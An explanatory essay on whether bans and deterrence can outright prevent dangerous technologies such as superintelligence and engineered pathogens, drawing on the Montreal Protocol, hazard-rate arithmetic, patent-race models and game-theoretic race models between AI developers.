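# Preventing a Dangerous Technology Outright: Bans, Non-Proliferation and the Limits of Deterrence

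## What it means to prevent a project rather than slow it

Preventing a technology outright means trying to ensure that nobody anywhere completes it. Most regulation aims only to make an activity less common. Laws against burglary, for example, make the offence riskier and therefore rarer, and a legislature that halves the burglary rate has done well. Some researchers and campaigners argue that for a small number of technologies, reducing the number of projects is not enough, because the first to succeed could do severe and irreversible harm. Their usual examples are superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks) and pathogens engineered to spread between people. Whether laws and institutions can stop such projects altogether, and what would have to be given up to do so, depends a good deal on what counts as stopping them.

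### The basic terms

A *dangerous project* is an organised effort to build something whose first completion could cause severe, irreversible harm. A government, a company or a few people with a rented laboratory could run one. Several such projects form a *first-success race* if the outcome is settled as soon as any one of them finishes. The participants need not see themselves as competitors, or even know of each other.

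The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a success occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Statisticians use the same idea for deaths and machine failures. If a project's hazard rate is 2% a year, there is a 2% chance of a success in any year that begins with none so far. Cheaper equipment raises the rate, and competent inspectors lower it.

*Rate reduction* is any arrangement that makes success less likely in each period, or delays it, without ruling it out. Deterrence is one form of rate reduction, including the version for rival states that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes. *Outright prevention* is an arrangement meant to ensure that no project succeeds while it is in force. The arrangement can be temporary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,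 2025) proposes a halt that lasts until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, which might take a long time.

The word "ban" covers both preventing a project and slowing it. A law that forbids a project and threatens ten years in prison is rate reduction, because someone willing to risk the sentence can still go ahead. A measure that removes the only supply of an essential material comes much closer to outright prevention, even if it carries no penalty. Outright prevention refers to the aim of stopping every such project, whether or not the measure succeeds.

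### Harm that adds up and harm that needs one success

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful ban in environmental law, and it shows that an incomplete ban can still achieve a lot against some kinds of harm. It restricts about a hundred chemicals, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in industry, which rise into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Every country has ratified it, and governments have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, as Down To Earth reports in *Repair delayed* (2026). Under current policies, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

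People have violated the treaty on a large scale. It banned production of CFC-11 from 2010, yet emissions rose between 2014 and 2017, and investigators traced about half of the illegal pollution to eastern China, according to Science News. Researchers noticed only in 2018, when atmospheric levels of the gas stopped falling as expected. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimate that the region's stock of CFC-11 produced but not yet released was up to 112,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013. But by 2019 global emissions were back to their 2008–2012 average, and Park and colleagues think the world has probably avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

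The treaty also has a large loophole. Its drafters exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, assuming that only about 0.5% would escape and that production would shrink. According to research described by Down To Earth, about 3.6% escapes, and use of these ingredients grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If nothing changes, this would delay the ozone layer's recovery at mid-latitudes by about seven years (the range is six to eleven), but would not prevent it. The delay still matters, particularly for skin cancer.

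Partial compliance works well for CFCs because the damage adds up. Each tonne does a little harm wherever it is released, so keeping any tonne out of the air helps a little. In 2026 the weather produced the seventh-largest Antarctic ozone hole in 48 years of monitoring. Even so, a scientist quoted by the US agency NOAA (2026) estimated that the hole was 1 to 2 million square miles smaller than it could have been if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

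If a hundred factories each emit the same amount of a harmful gas and ninety-five obey a ban, emissions fall by 95% and the ban mostly succeeds. A ban works differently when a hundred laboratories are each trying to build something that does its full damage once any of them finishes. Even if ninety-five obey and close, the world suffers the same harm as it would with no ban if one of the other five finishes.

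In the second case, the compliance rate is a poor measure of whether the ban has worked. If the five holdouts were already ahead of the rest, closing the other ninety-five may not have delayed the first completion at all, but if the five are incompetent, the ban may have worked perfectly. The result depends on who the holdouts are and how close they are to finishing. Having fewer projects usually lowers the hazard rate and so gives some extra time, but it doesn't guarantee that no project will ever finish.

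The two cases also differ in how late a violation can be corrected. The CFC-11 producers had broken the rules for years before anyone noticed, and the response still came soon enough to matter. In a first-success race, a violation has to be discovered and stopped before the project is finished.

Risks with similarly severe worst cases can involve different kinds of harm. Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*, reviewed in *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), discusses four risks that could end advanced civilisation: asteroid impacts, a runaway chain reaction started in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. Climate change is additive, so every tonne of emissions avoided helps. The accelerator scenario needs only one event, so the whole catastrophe would remain possible even if the number of risky experiments were cut by 95%.

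### Where the problem sits among global public goods

Preventing a dangerous technology is what economists call a public good. Its benefits reach everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person can enjoy them without leaving less for others. Governments supply such goods at home by taxing and compelling people. No equivalent authority exists between states, so each country is tempted to let the others carry the burden.

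The economist Scott Barrett argues that these problems differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how individual contributions combine. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) distinguishes three patterns, and his later book *Why Cooperate?* extends the scheme to five. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces the longer version. Leaving out its fifth class, the setting of common standards, it looks like this:

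| Class | Supply depends on | Some of Barrett's examples | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort, by one country or a group | Asteroid defence, knowledge, geoengineering | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Ozone protection, climate change mitigation | Yes |
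| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research | Yes |

Preventing a dangerous project looks like mutual restraint, but that term only tells us that countries have to abstain, not how much harm follows if one of them doesn't. Barrett's examples of mutual restraint are closely related to preventing a project, but they are mixed, and a single violation doesn't always defeat the purpose. A ban on nuclear testing keeps most of its value if one country breaks it once, and so, arguably, does a non-proliferation regime after one more state acquires a bomb. In the Task Force chapter, Barrett even introduces the gains from mutual restraint with CFCs, the standard case of additive harm, although ozone protection is an aggregate effort.

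The weakest-link class is the better guide to outright prevention. Barrett's clearest example is eradicating a disease, where failure in a single country foils the whole effort. He puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class because a pathogen released anywhere endangers everyone. A first-success race has this structure because the most capable project can produce the harm alone, as in a single best effort, so preventing the harm requires every potential builder to refrain or fail. Outright prevention is therefore hard, because it requires mutual restraint and also has a weakest-link structure.

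Weakest-link efforts have a poor record. When Barrett wrote in 2006, campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed, and smallpox was the only success. The yellow fever campaign ended after its organisers found that monkeys in Brazil carried the disease, since vaccinating people could not eliminate it from the monkeys. Even the smallpox campaign nearly failed, although an extra outlay of about $100 million over ten years saved the world roughly $1.35 billion every year.

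Smallpox eradication also had an advantage that a ban on a dangerous project may lack. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, since it could then stop vaccinating for good. Barrett calls this a coordination game, in which each country wants to do its part provided the others do theirs. In a first-success race, the last holdout may face the opposite incentive. If its leaders think they could control the finished product, everyone else's restraint makes building it more attractive, because they would be the only ones to have it. If they think it would destroy them too, they have no reason to build it, and a ban needs little enforcement against them. Much of the disagreement about whether a ban could hold is therefore about whether the technology could be controlled, or whether leaders will believe it could.

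A second disadvantage is that restraint has to continue for as long as anyone could still build the technology, whereas vaccination can stop once a disease has been eradicated.

Some technology bans may not supply a public good at all. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* extends the label to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the same title, objects that few people worldwide may have an informed opinion on either, and that the predictions of danger could become obsolete. Anomaly finds the framework attractive because it deals with outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Preventing a project that would kill people everywhere clearly meets that standard, but if the project might either kill them or cure their diseases, whether preventing it is a public good depends on the estimated odds.

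### The argument for outright prevention

The case for preventing a dangerous project, rather than merely discouraging it, has five steps:

1. One success is enough to cause the harm, and nobody can undo it.
2. Any positive hazard rate that lasts leads to a success in the end.
3. Deterrence always leaves a positive hazard rate.
4. So only outright prevention is adequate.
5. Outright prevention is achievable at an acceptable price.

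The first premise is a factual claim about a particular technology, and people dispute it for nearly every technology on the list. For the accelerator, they dispute whether the chain reaction is physically possible. Nuclear weapons are a more instructive case. The United States completed the first bomb in 1945, but the harm followed from decisions to use the weapon, and no state has used one in war since that year. Completing the bomb did not by itself cause the harm, because the builder controlled whether to use it. For technologies like this, premise 1 is false as it stands, and what needs preventing is use, spread, or both.

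Premise 1 may or may not hold for superintelligence. If the first builder can control it, completing it could bring enormous benefits or lasting dominance over everyone else, depending on who the builder is and what they want. Rivals might well call that dominance irreversible harm, but the builder would not. If the first builder cannot control it, premise 1 holds in its strongest form, since the builder is among the victims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take that view in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone.

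Others find this risk speculative or extremely unlikely. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* mentions that objection and sets it aside, but it starts from a more modest premise than Yudkowsky and Soares do. It holds that in some realistic scenarios, failing to restrain development leads to the death or disempowerment of the whole human species. This premise may be easier to defend, but if the harm from a first success is only probable, step 4 no longer follows automatically, and the case for prevention depends on weighing that probability against the downsides in premise 5.

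Premise 2 is mathematical, and it depends on the word "lasts". If the rate falls towards zero quickly enough, a success may never happen, and even a steady rate may be tolerable if the danger will eventually end, for instance because someone finds a defence. Premise 3 rests on how deterrence works. A threat works by changing people's decisions, so it does not stop those who are unmoved by it or expect to escape it.

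Step 4 assumes that prevention works as intended, while judging deterrence by how it works in practice. An actual ban has smugglers, corrupt inspectors and governments that never joined. If these leave a positive hazard rate, premise 2 applies to the ban as well. Outright prevention and deterrence then differ in degree, and should be compared by the rates they achieve and the burdens they impose. The argument keeps its full force only if some arrangement can bring the rate to zero, or so close that the remaining risk doesn't matter over the period in question.

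Yudkowsky and Soares think the burden of a ban on superintelligence could be modest. Most people do not own dozens of top-end AI chips, they point out, and a ban could leave today's chatbots running and make exceptions for narrow medical AI. But they add that what stays legal depends on what inspectors can verify. If inspectors can't reliably tell dangerous AI development from ordinary computing, a ban that must stop every dangerous project has to cover a good deal of harmless work too.

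## What a lower rate achieves when only the first success counts

Premise 2 of the argument for outright prevention holds that any positive hazard rate, if it lasts, eventually leads to a success. Economists worked out most of the relevant mathematics around 1980 to study patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to finish collects the prize. If the first to finish causes a catastrophe instead, the same equations give the chance that it happens by a certain date.

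### Ten projects at 1% a year

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, gives each firm a hazard rate that depends on how much it invests and then stays constant. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, keep this set-up but change when firms pay their costs. Write λi for the rate of project i. Over a single day, the chance that any of several independent projects succeeds is almost exactly the sum of their separate chances, so the rates add up to a total rate, Λ. Getting through a longer period T without a success means getting through every day in it, and multiplying all those daily chances together gives

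chance of no success by time T = exp(−ΛT)

where exp(−x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x.

Suppose ten projects each have a rate of 1% a year, so that Λ is 10% a year. The chance that all ten fail for 30 years is exp(−3), or 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of a success. Lower rates give these results:

| Arrangement | Total rate per year | Success within 30 years | Success within 100 years | Average wait |
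|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten projects at 1% each | 10% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 10 years |
| Every rate halved | 5% | 78% | 99% | 20 years |
| Every rate cut by 90%, or nine of the ten projects closed | 1% | 26% | 63% | 100 years |
| Every rate cut by 99.7% | 0.03% | 1% | 3% | About 3,000 years |

Halving the rate doubles the average wait for the first success. That delay may matter a lot to the people alive in those years, but a success within 30 years remains likely, so halving the rate achieves less here than it would for a burglary law. Keeping the 30-year chance under 1% requires a total rate of about 0.03% a year, roughly one three-hundredth of the original.

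Most of the benefit comes from the last few closures. Closing the first of the ten projects lowers the 30-year chance of a success from 95% to 93%, while closing the tenth lowers it from 26% to zero. A government that closes only five therefore gets much less than half the protection. The last project is probably also the hardest to close.

The ten projects are unlikely to be equally good. Suppose one has a rate of 5.5% and the other nine have 0.5% each, for the same total of 10%. In Loury's model, a project's chance of finishing first is its share of the total rate, so the leader has a 55% chance. Closing the other nine still leaves an 81% chance of a success within 30 years. Closing only the leader leaves a slightly lower chance, 74%.

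These figures hold the remaining projects' effort fixed, but a project may change its effort when its rivals close. If nine of ten firms closed, the last would invest more in Loury's model, where firms pay up front, and less in Lee and Wilde's, where firms keep paying until one wins.

Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford University, estimates the probability of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, within a range of 0.3% to 3%. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of such a war within a century would be 63%. It would be 26% at the low end of his range and 95% at the high end.

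A limit on a rate can also sound stricter than it is. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes capping the existential risk each leading AI company may incur, for example at 1% a month. Three companies that each stayed at that cap would together produce a 30% chance of catastrophe within a year and 83% within five years. A monthly cap on its own doesn't limit total risk, so it makes sense only for a short period or if companies stay well below it.

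### A race against a protective technology

All of this assumes that a success would be dangerous whenever it came. Suppose instead that researchers are working on a protective technology that would make any later success harmless, and that it arrives at a constant rate μ. The chance that a dangerous success comes first is then Λ/(Λ+μ), the share of the combined rate that comes from dangerous successes.

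If the dangerous and protective technologies each arrive at a rate of 10% a year, the dangerous one has a 50% chance of coming first. Halving its rate, Λ, lowers this to 33%, and cutting Λ by 90% lowers it to 9%. These chances cover all future time, not just the next 30 years. Without a protective technology, the same 90% cut leaves a 63% chance of a success within a century, and the chance keeps rising towards 100% after that. So reducing the rate can permanently lower the risk if the reduction only has to last until a defence arrives.

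Even then, a very high standard of safety is hard to meet. Getting the chance below 1% requires cutting Λ to about a ninety-ninth of μ, from 10% a year to 0.1%. A defence must also be possible. If there is only an even chance that it is, the 9% rises to 55%.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so doubling μ achieves as much as halving Λ. This is a reason to spend money on protection as well as enforcement. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if one places no value on future generations.

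A restriction that slows attack and defence equally therefore only causes delay in this model, since halving both rates leaves the chance at 50%. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that restrictions would generally have this defect. In a 1955 essay quoted in Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that efforts to keep military science secret work for perhaps five years.

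Clancy replies that a few years of separation could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform what defenders can do. He imagines a philanthropist whose grants speed up academic science, so that individuals can engineer deadly viruses sooner, while the defences are expected to come from AI companies that the grants don't affect. The grants then raise Λ without changing μ, and slowing academic biology would lower Λ without changing μ. The case for slowing academic biology would be much weaker if the defences were going to come from it too.

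### Hazards that fall without reaching zero

A success can also be avoided without any single decisive defence if the hazard rate falls fast enough. When the rate changes over time, the cumulative hazard H, which is the area under the curve of the rate over time, replaces ΛT. The chance of no success is then exp(−H). At a constant 10% a year, H grows without limit. If the rate starts at 10% and halves every ten years, H never exceeds 1.44, which gives a 24% chance that no success ever occurs, even though the rate never reaches zero. Starting at 5% instead raises that chance to 49%.

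However, the rate has to fall fast enough. A rate could also start at 10% and reach 5% after ten years, but then take 20 years to halve again and another 40 to halve after that. The chance of no success would be 50% after ten years, 10% after 90 years and 1% after 990 years, and it would keep shrinking towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the general condition that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard is finite. A rate that declines in proportion to 1/t, as this one eventually does, falls just too slowly to meet this condition.

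*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) had reached a similar result for annual probabilities. If the annual probability of war shrinks by a constant proportion each year, the probability that war ever occurs stays below 1, whatever the starting annual probability. It goes to 1 if the annual probability doesn't fall, or if the yearly reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate. If the annual probability started at Hellman's 1% and fell by 5% of its value each year, the eventual probability of nuclear war would be about 18%.

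A ban satisfies this condition only if it becomes steadily more effective, or if something else makes the project harder or less dangerous. If enforcement stays at its initial standard, the rate may rise, because methods tend to get cheaper. If the total rate starts at 0.03% a year and doubles every decade, the chance of at least one success is 3% over 30 years and 24% over 60.

Forecasts for biology offer a little support for a falling hazard. Clancy reports median answers from a tournament in which subject experts and generalist forecasters with good track records estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts put it at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05% a year after that. The generalists' answers (0.25%, 1.5% and 4%) imply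 a nearly flat rate of 0.05% to 0.06% a year throughout. Each answer is the median for a separate question, so together they may not match any one person's view of how the risk changes. The two groups also disagree more about the next few decades than about the second half of the century.

We may also not know the true rate, or whether the projects can succeed at all. If there is an even chance that the ten projects are attempting something impossible, the chance of a success can never exceed 50%, however long they try. Each year of failure is some evidence that the task is impossible, so a reasonable observer's estimate of the hazard falls even though nobody has acted to reduce it.

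### Chance discoveries and accumulated progress

The constant-rate model assumes that past work does not improve a team's chances. A team that has worked for twenty years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one with the same budget that started this morning. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. The assumption may suit a laboratory that tests random compounds until one works, but it suits a construction project badly, because a half-built factory is real progress towards a finished one.

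At the other extreme is a project that takes a fixed amount of work. The table compares three projects that would each take 20 years on average at full speed and 40 years at half speed:

| How the project advances | Success within 30 years, full speed | Within 30 years, half speed | Within 50 years, full speed | Within 50 years, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chance discovery at 5% a year | 78% | 53% | 92% | 71% |
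| Two chance discoveries in sequence, each at 10% a year | 80% | 44% | 96% | 71% |
| Twenty years of predictable work | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Halving the speed of the predictable project delays its completion by exactly 20 years, from year 20 to year 40. Whether that is better than slowing a chance discovery depends on what people do with the time. If a defence will be ready in 35 years, slowing the predictable project solves the problem completely, whereas a slowed chance discovery might still come in the first week. If no defence is coming, slowing the predictable project only postpones the danger.

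The number of projects matters much less in this case. Suppose ten identical teams start the same 20-year job on the same day and share no results. Closing nine of them doesn't delay the first completion, although in the constant-rate model it removes 90% of the hazard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing a risky technology and makes a related assumption. The hazard depends only on the more advanced company's position and disappears once both have stopped.

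Success in most research probably depends partly on luck and partly on accumulated work. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) models this with a hazard rate that has two parts, one that depends on current effort and another that depends on a stock of knowledge built up by past effort. The stock can also decay, for instance as experienced staff leave. Decay makes a temporary halt more useful, because a team that stops for ten years may forget part of what it knew, which would set it back further than the ten years it would lose if nothing decayed.

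Doraszelski's model also applies to experiments that take time to finish, such as growing bacterial cultures. The stock then consists of experiments already under way, so an order against new experiments doesn't bring the hazard to zero immediately. Suppose the running experiments carry a hazard of 5% a year on the day of the order, and those still running finish at a continuous rate of 50% a year. The cumulative hazard still to come is 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 0.1, which gives a nearly 10% chance of a success even if everyone obeys the order. Preventing a success outright therefore requires destroying the existing cultures as well as forbidding new ones.

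### Does slower technology mean less total risk?

Economists have asked the same question about technological progress as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing it often fails to reduce the total risk of existential catastrophe and can increase it. The effect of slowing progress depends largely on whether the risk comes from having a technology or from developing it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "state risk" for danger that depends only on the level of technology. Nuclear arsenals, for example, pose some danger every year they exist. If all risk is of this kind, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level, so it lowers the cumulative hazard or, where catastrophe is inevitable anyway, leaves the outcome unchanged. Stopping permanently at a level with any positive hazard guarantees an eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock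 that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

This argument needs a reason to expect that later technology will be safer. One proposed reason is rising wealth. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a sensible government sacrifices more consumption for safety. The hazard can then rise at first and fall later. In an illustrative simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. The result is sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the boundary case, the hazard declines like 1/t even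 under the best policy, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that an earlier version of this model ties existential risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from growth in technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model meets the criticism. It lets technology raise the hazard directly, but it also makes two large assumptions, that a richer society can always lower the hazard without consuming less and that governments choose the best policy available. They concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes such a failure, in which transformative AI runs the world, nobody mitigates the risk, and faster growth raises the extinction hazard.

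The dangerous projects in a first-success race mostly carry transition risk, the risk that comes from developing something new. If each new development carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, slowing the developments down leaves the total chance the same, but never doing the later ones lowers it. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it, when development adds to the risk, "complete stagnation" is the safest path, even though slower progress may be no safer than faster. This is probably the best support the economics offers for preventing a project rather than slowing it.

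This doesn't mean a society should stop all progress, because most of the real world has both kinds of risk. A later, 2025 version of the paper concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But that growth rate covers every technology at once, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that delaying a particular technology may work better than slowing everything. A narrow ban on one project therefore avoids most of their objection, which applies more to a ban that also holds back vaccines or the wealth that pays for them.

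Gan makes a similar distinction for AI. Operating a powerful model adds risk every month it runs, while advancing to a stronger one adds risk per unit of progress, however long the advance takes. Slowing down therefore increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, unless researchers use the extra time to make the models safer. One scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, covers development from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a lab first spends a year only on safety research, then follows the same development path with most of its computing power still on safety, the chance falls to 8%.

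That 8% assumes safety research is 69% as productive as in Gan's central case. If it were less than 57% as productive, no policy could both keep monthly hazard under the scenario's cap and limit the delay to a year. Nobody has measured this productivity, and 75% is high compared with other forecasts. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. Gan's main calculation also stops counting risk when development finishes, because it assumes that an AI still under control by then can help keep its successors safe. The pause's success in this scenario depends on that assumption.

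### The version of premise 2 that survives

Premise 2 is true if "lasts" means that the hazard rate stays forever above some fixed positive level, however low. More generally, a success is certain eventually if the total hazard grows without limit, but may never happen if the rate falls fast enough to keep that total finite, or if a defence ends the danger.

Even where a success is certain in the end, it can take a very long time. At 0.03% a year a success is as certain eventually as at 10% a year, but the average wait is about 3,000 years instead of ten. Few people would reject an arrangement because it might fail thousands of years from now. The premise is more useful when restated to say that the chance of a success depends on the cumulative hazard over the whole period of danger, so a longer period requires a lower rate.

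Step 4 of the argument, that only outright prevention is adequate, then becomes a claim about how far a policy must lower the rate. To keep the total chance at 1%, the rate can average about 0.1% a year if the danger lasts ten years, 0.03% if it lasts 30, and 0.01% if it lasts a century. Deterrence could in principle achieve any of these rates, while a ban that some projects evade could fail to achieve even the highest. In the example with ten projects, though, even the ten-year figure requires cutting the total rate by 99%. If threats stop nine of the projects completely and the tenth ignores them, the total rate is still 1% a year, ten times too high.

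## When threats deter a racer and when they do not

Premise 3 of the argument for outright prevention is that deterrence always leaves a positive hazard rate. Whether this is true depends on what the racers stand to gain and what they expect their rivals to do.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. A would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. If p is the chance of punishment, F its size and G the gain, the offender refrains when

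pF > G

A burglar who expects to make $2,000 and has a 10% chance of getting caught won't steal if the penalty is worse than losing $20,000. For someone who cares only about averages, all that matters is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, so a government can catch half as many burglars and get the same effect by doubling the penalty.

Dangerous projects make this condition harder to meet in four ways. First, the prize may be very large. Suppose a company believes it has a 5% chance of building a superintelligence that it can control and that would earn it $10 trillion. Its expected gain is $500 billion, so with an even chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $1 trillion to deter it. For a government, the prize might be lasting military dominance, in which case its rivals could punish it only if it failed.

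*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals who each choose how much to restrain a risky technology. Less restraint gives a rival a stronger product but raises the chance of a disaster that hits everyone. If a small technological edge almost always decides who wins, all the rivals in the model choose no restraint, even though each fears the disaster far more than it values winning.

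The offender may also be unable to pay. A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but only up to the limit of what the offender can lose. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, whether it causes $20 billion of damage or ends civilisation. If it expects to gain $12 billion, even a fine that is certain to follow will not deter it. Managers can be imprisoned, but that penalty has a limit too.

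Punishment may also be impossible once the project is complete. If the project kills everyone, no court will be left, and if it gives the builder overwhelming power, the courts may survive but be unable to punish the builder. In these cases, a threat can deter only if the punishment is for the attempt and comes before the project is finished.

Finally, some actors do not weigh the consequences, or misjudge them because their beliefs are wildly wrong. A cult might want the catastrophe. A head of government might be certain that it won't happen, or might never learn that another country has made a threat.

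### One undeterred actor among a hundred

Suppose that 100 actors could each run a dangerous project, and that each has an independent 1% chance of being undeterrable. The chance that threats would work on all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one is undeterrable. With ten actors that chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is practically 100%. To reduce it to 1% with 100 actors, each actor's chance of being undeterrable would have to be about 0.01%.

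An undeterred actor may still fail to build the technology. Suppose there are 100 actors, threats have an independent 99% chance of deterring each one, and each undeterred actor has a constant 1% chance of succeeding per year. The chance that at least one succeeds within 30 years is then 23%. Without deterrence, all 100 would go ahead and a success would be practically certain. Threats this effective therefore reduce the risk greatly, but 23% is still far too high for a policy that aims for 1%.

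These figures are probably too high because they assume that whether one actor can be deterred is independent of whether others can. If a shared ideology or mistake makes actors undeterrable, they will tend to come in clusters. This lowers the chance that there are any, but if there is one, there may be several.

One reckless actor can also change how the others behave. In Polborn's model, the player who most wants to win determines how much restraint the group can sustain. The others match that player, because extra caution would lose them the contest without making anyone safer. Polborn also finds that when players value winning much less than they fear disaster, two rivals are more dangerous than several, because a small edge is less likely to change who wins in a larger field. But this finding applies to players who weigh the risks, and adding more capable actors still makes it more likely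 that one of them cannot be deterred.

"Always" is therefore too strong for premise 3. If only two or three governments could build the technology and all of them believed the threat, the hazard rate could be zero for as long as they believed it. The premise is close to true, though, if a hundred laboratories could build the technology.

### Punishment and denial

Around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of deterring an opponent. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens a cost afterwards. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Adding the chance of success, s, and the cost of trying, K, to Becker's condition shows where each one works. A racer's expected payoff is

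sG − pF − K

and the racer refrains if this is negative. Punishment raises pF, while denial lowers s or raises K. In the example of the company that hopes to earn $10 trillion, cutting the chance of success from 5% to 0.5% lowers the expected gain to $50 billion. A penalty of just over $100 billion is then enough, instead of $1 trillion.

Denial can also stop racers it fails to deter, which punishment cannot. A strong vault discourages burglars who calculate, and it stops many of those who try anyway. Lowering s lowers the hazard rate whether or not the racer changes its mind, so denial works against bankrupt companies and cults, and it does not depend on anyone surviving the catastrophe. If s reaches zero for everybody, denial becomes outright prevention. However, denial has to work against every attempt, including attempts with better tools, whereas a threat requires little effort until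 somebody ignores it.

### A catastrophe that restrains nobody

If the catastrophe would hit the racers as well, one might expect them to hold back without any threat from outside. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not, however bad the catastrophe is. The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do. In its winner-takes-all form, it works like this:

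1. Two states are racing to deploy AGI, which costs I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D.
2. The leader, which deploys first, expects πV − (1 − π)D − I.
3. The follower expects −(1 − π)D. It wins nothing but shares the catastrophe.
4. Each state prefers leading to following if the leader's payoff is higher. The loss from the catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition is simply πV > I.

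Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI is safe with probability 80%, and each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The leader expects −130 and the follower −200. Both expect a loss, but leading is better by 70, so each state tries to deploy first. If each would lose 10,000 instead, the leader expects −1,930 and the follower −2,000, and leading is still better by 70.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. With the catastrophe set at 1,000, the range runs from 12.5 to 262.5. At 10,000, it runs from 12.5 to about 2,500. A worse catastrophe doesn't make the states more cautious, so they expect to lose from more of their deployments.

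The effect can be more perverse if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 85% and the rival's at 80%. Leading then seems to reduce the chance of ruin by five percentage points, which is worth 50 if the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000. That is more than the cost of deployment, so each state would deploy even if the AI had no economic value, and a larger potential catastrophe would speed up the race. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, could also speed up the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

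The result depends heavily on the assumption, used for the follower's payoff in step 3, that if one state holds back, the other deploys anyway at the same risk. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is much better than −130, but neither can bring that about alone. Tan's race differs in this way from a nuclear standoff, where a state that decides against a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the cost of nuclear war counts against striking and does not cancel out.

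Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a liability that falls only on the state that deploys, so that it no longer cancels out. To make that state as cautious as a planner who counts the harm to both sides, the liability has to be twice the harm to each side, or 2,000 in the example. Since nobody could collect it after an extinction, Tan would have racers deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate.

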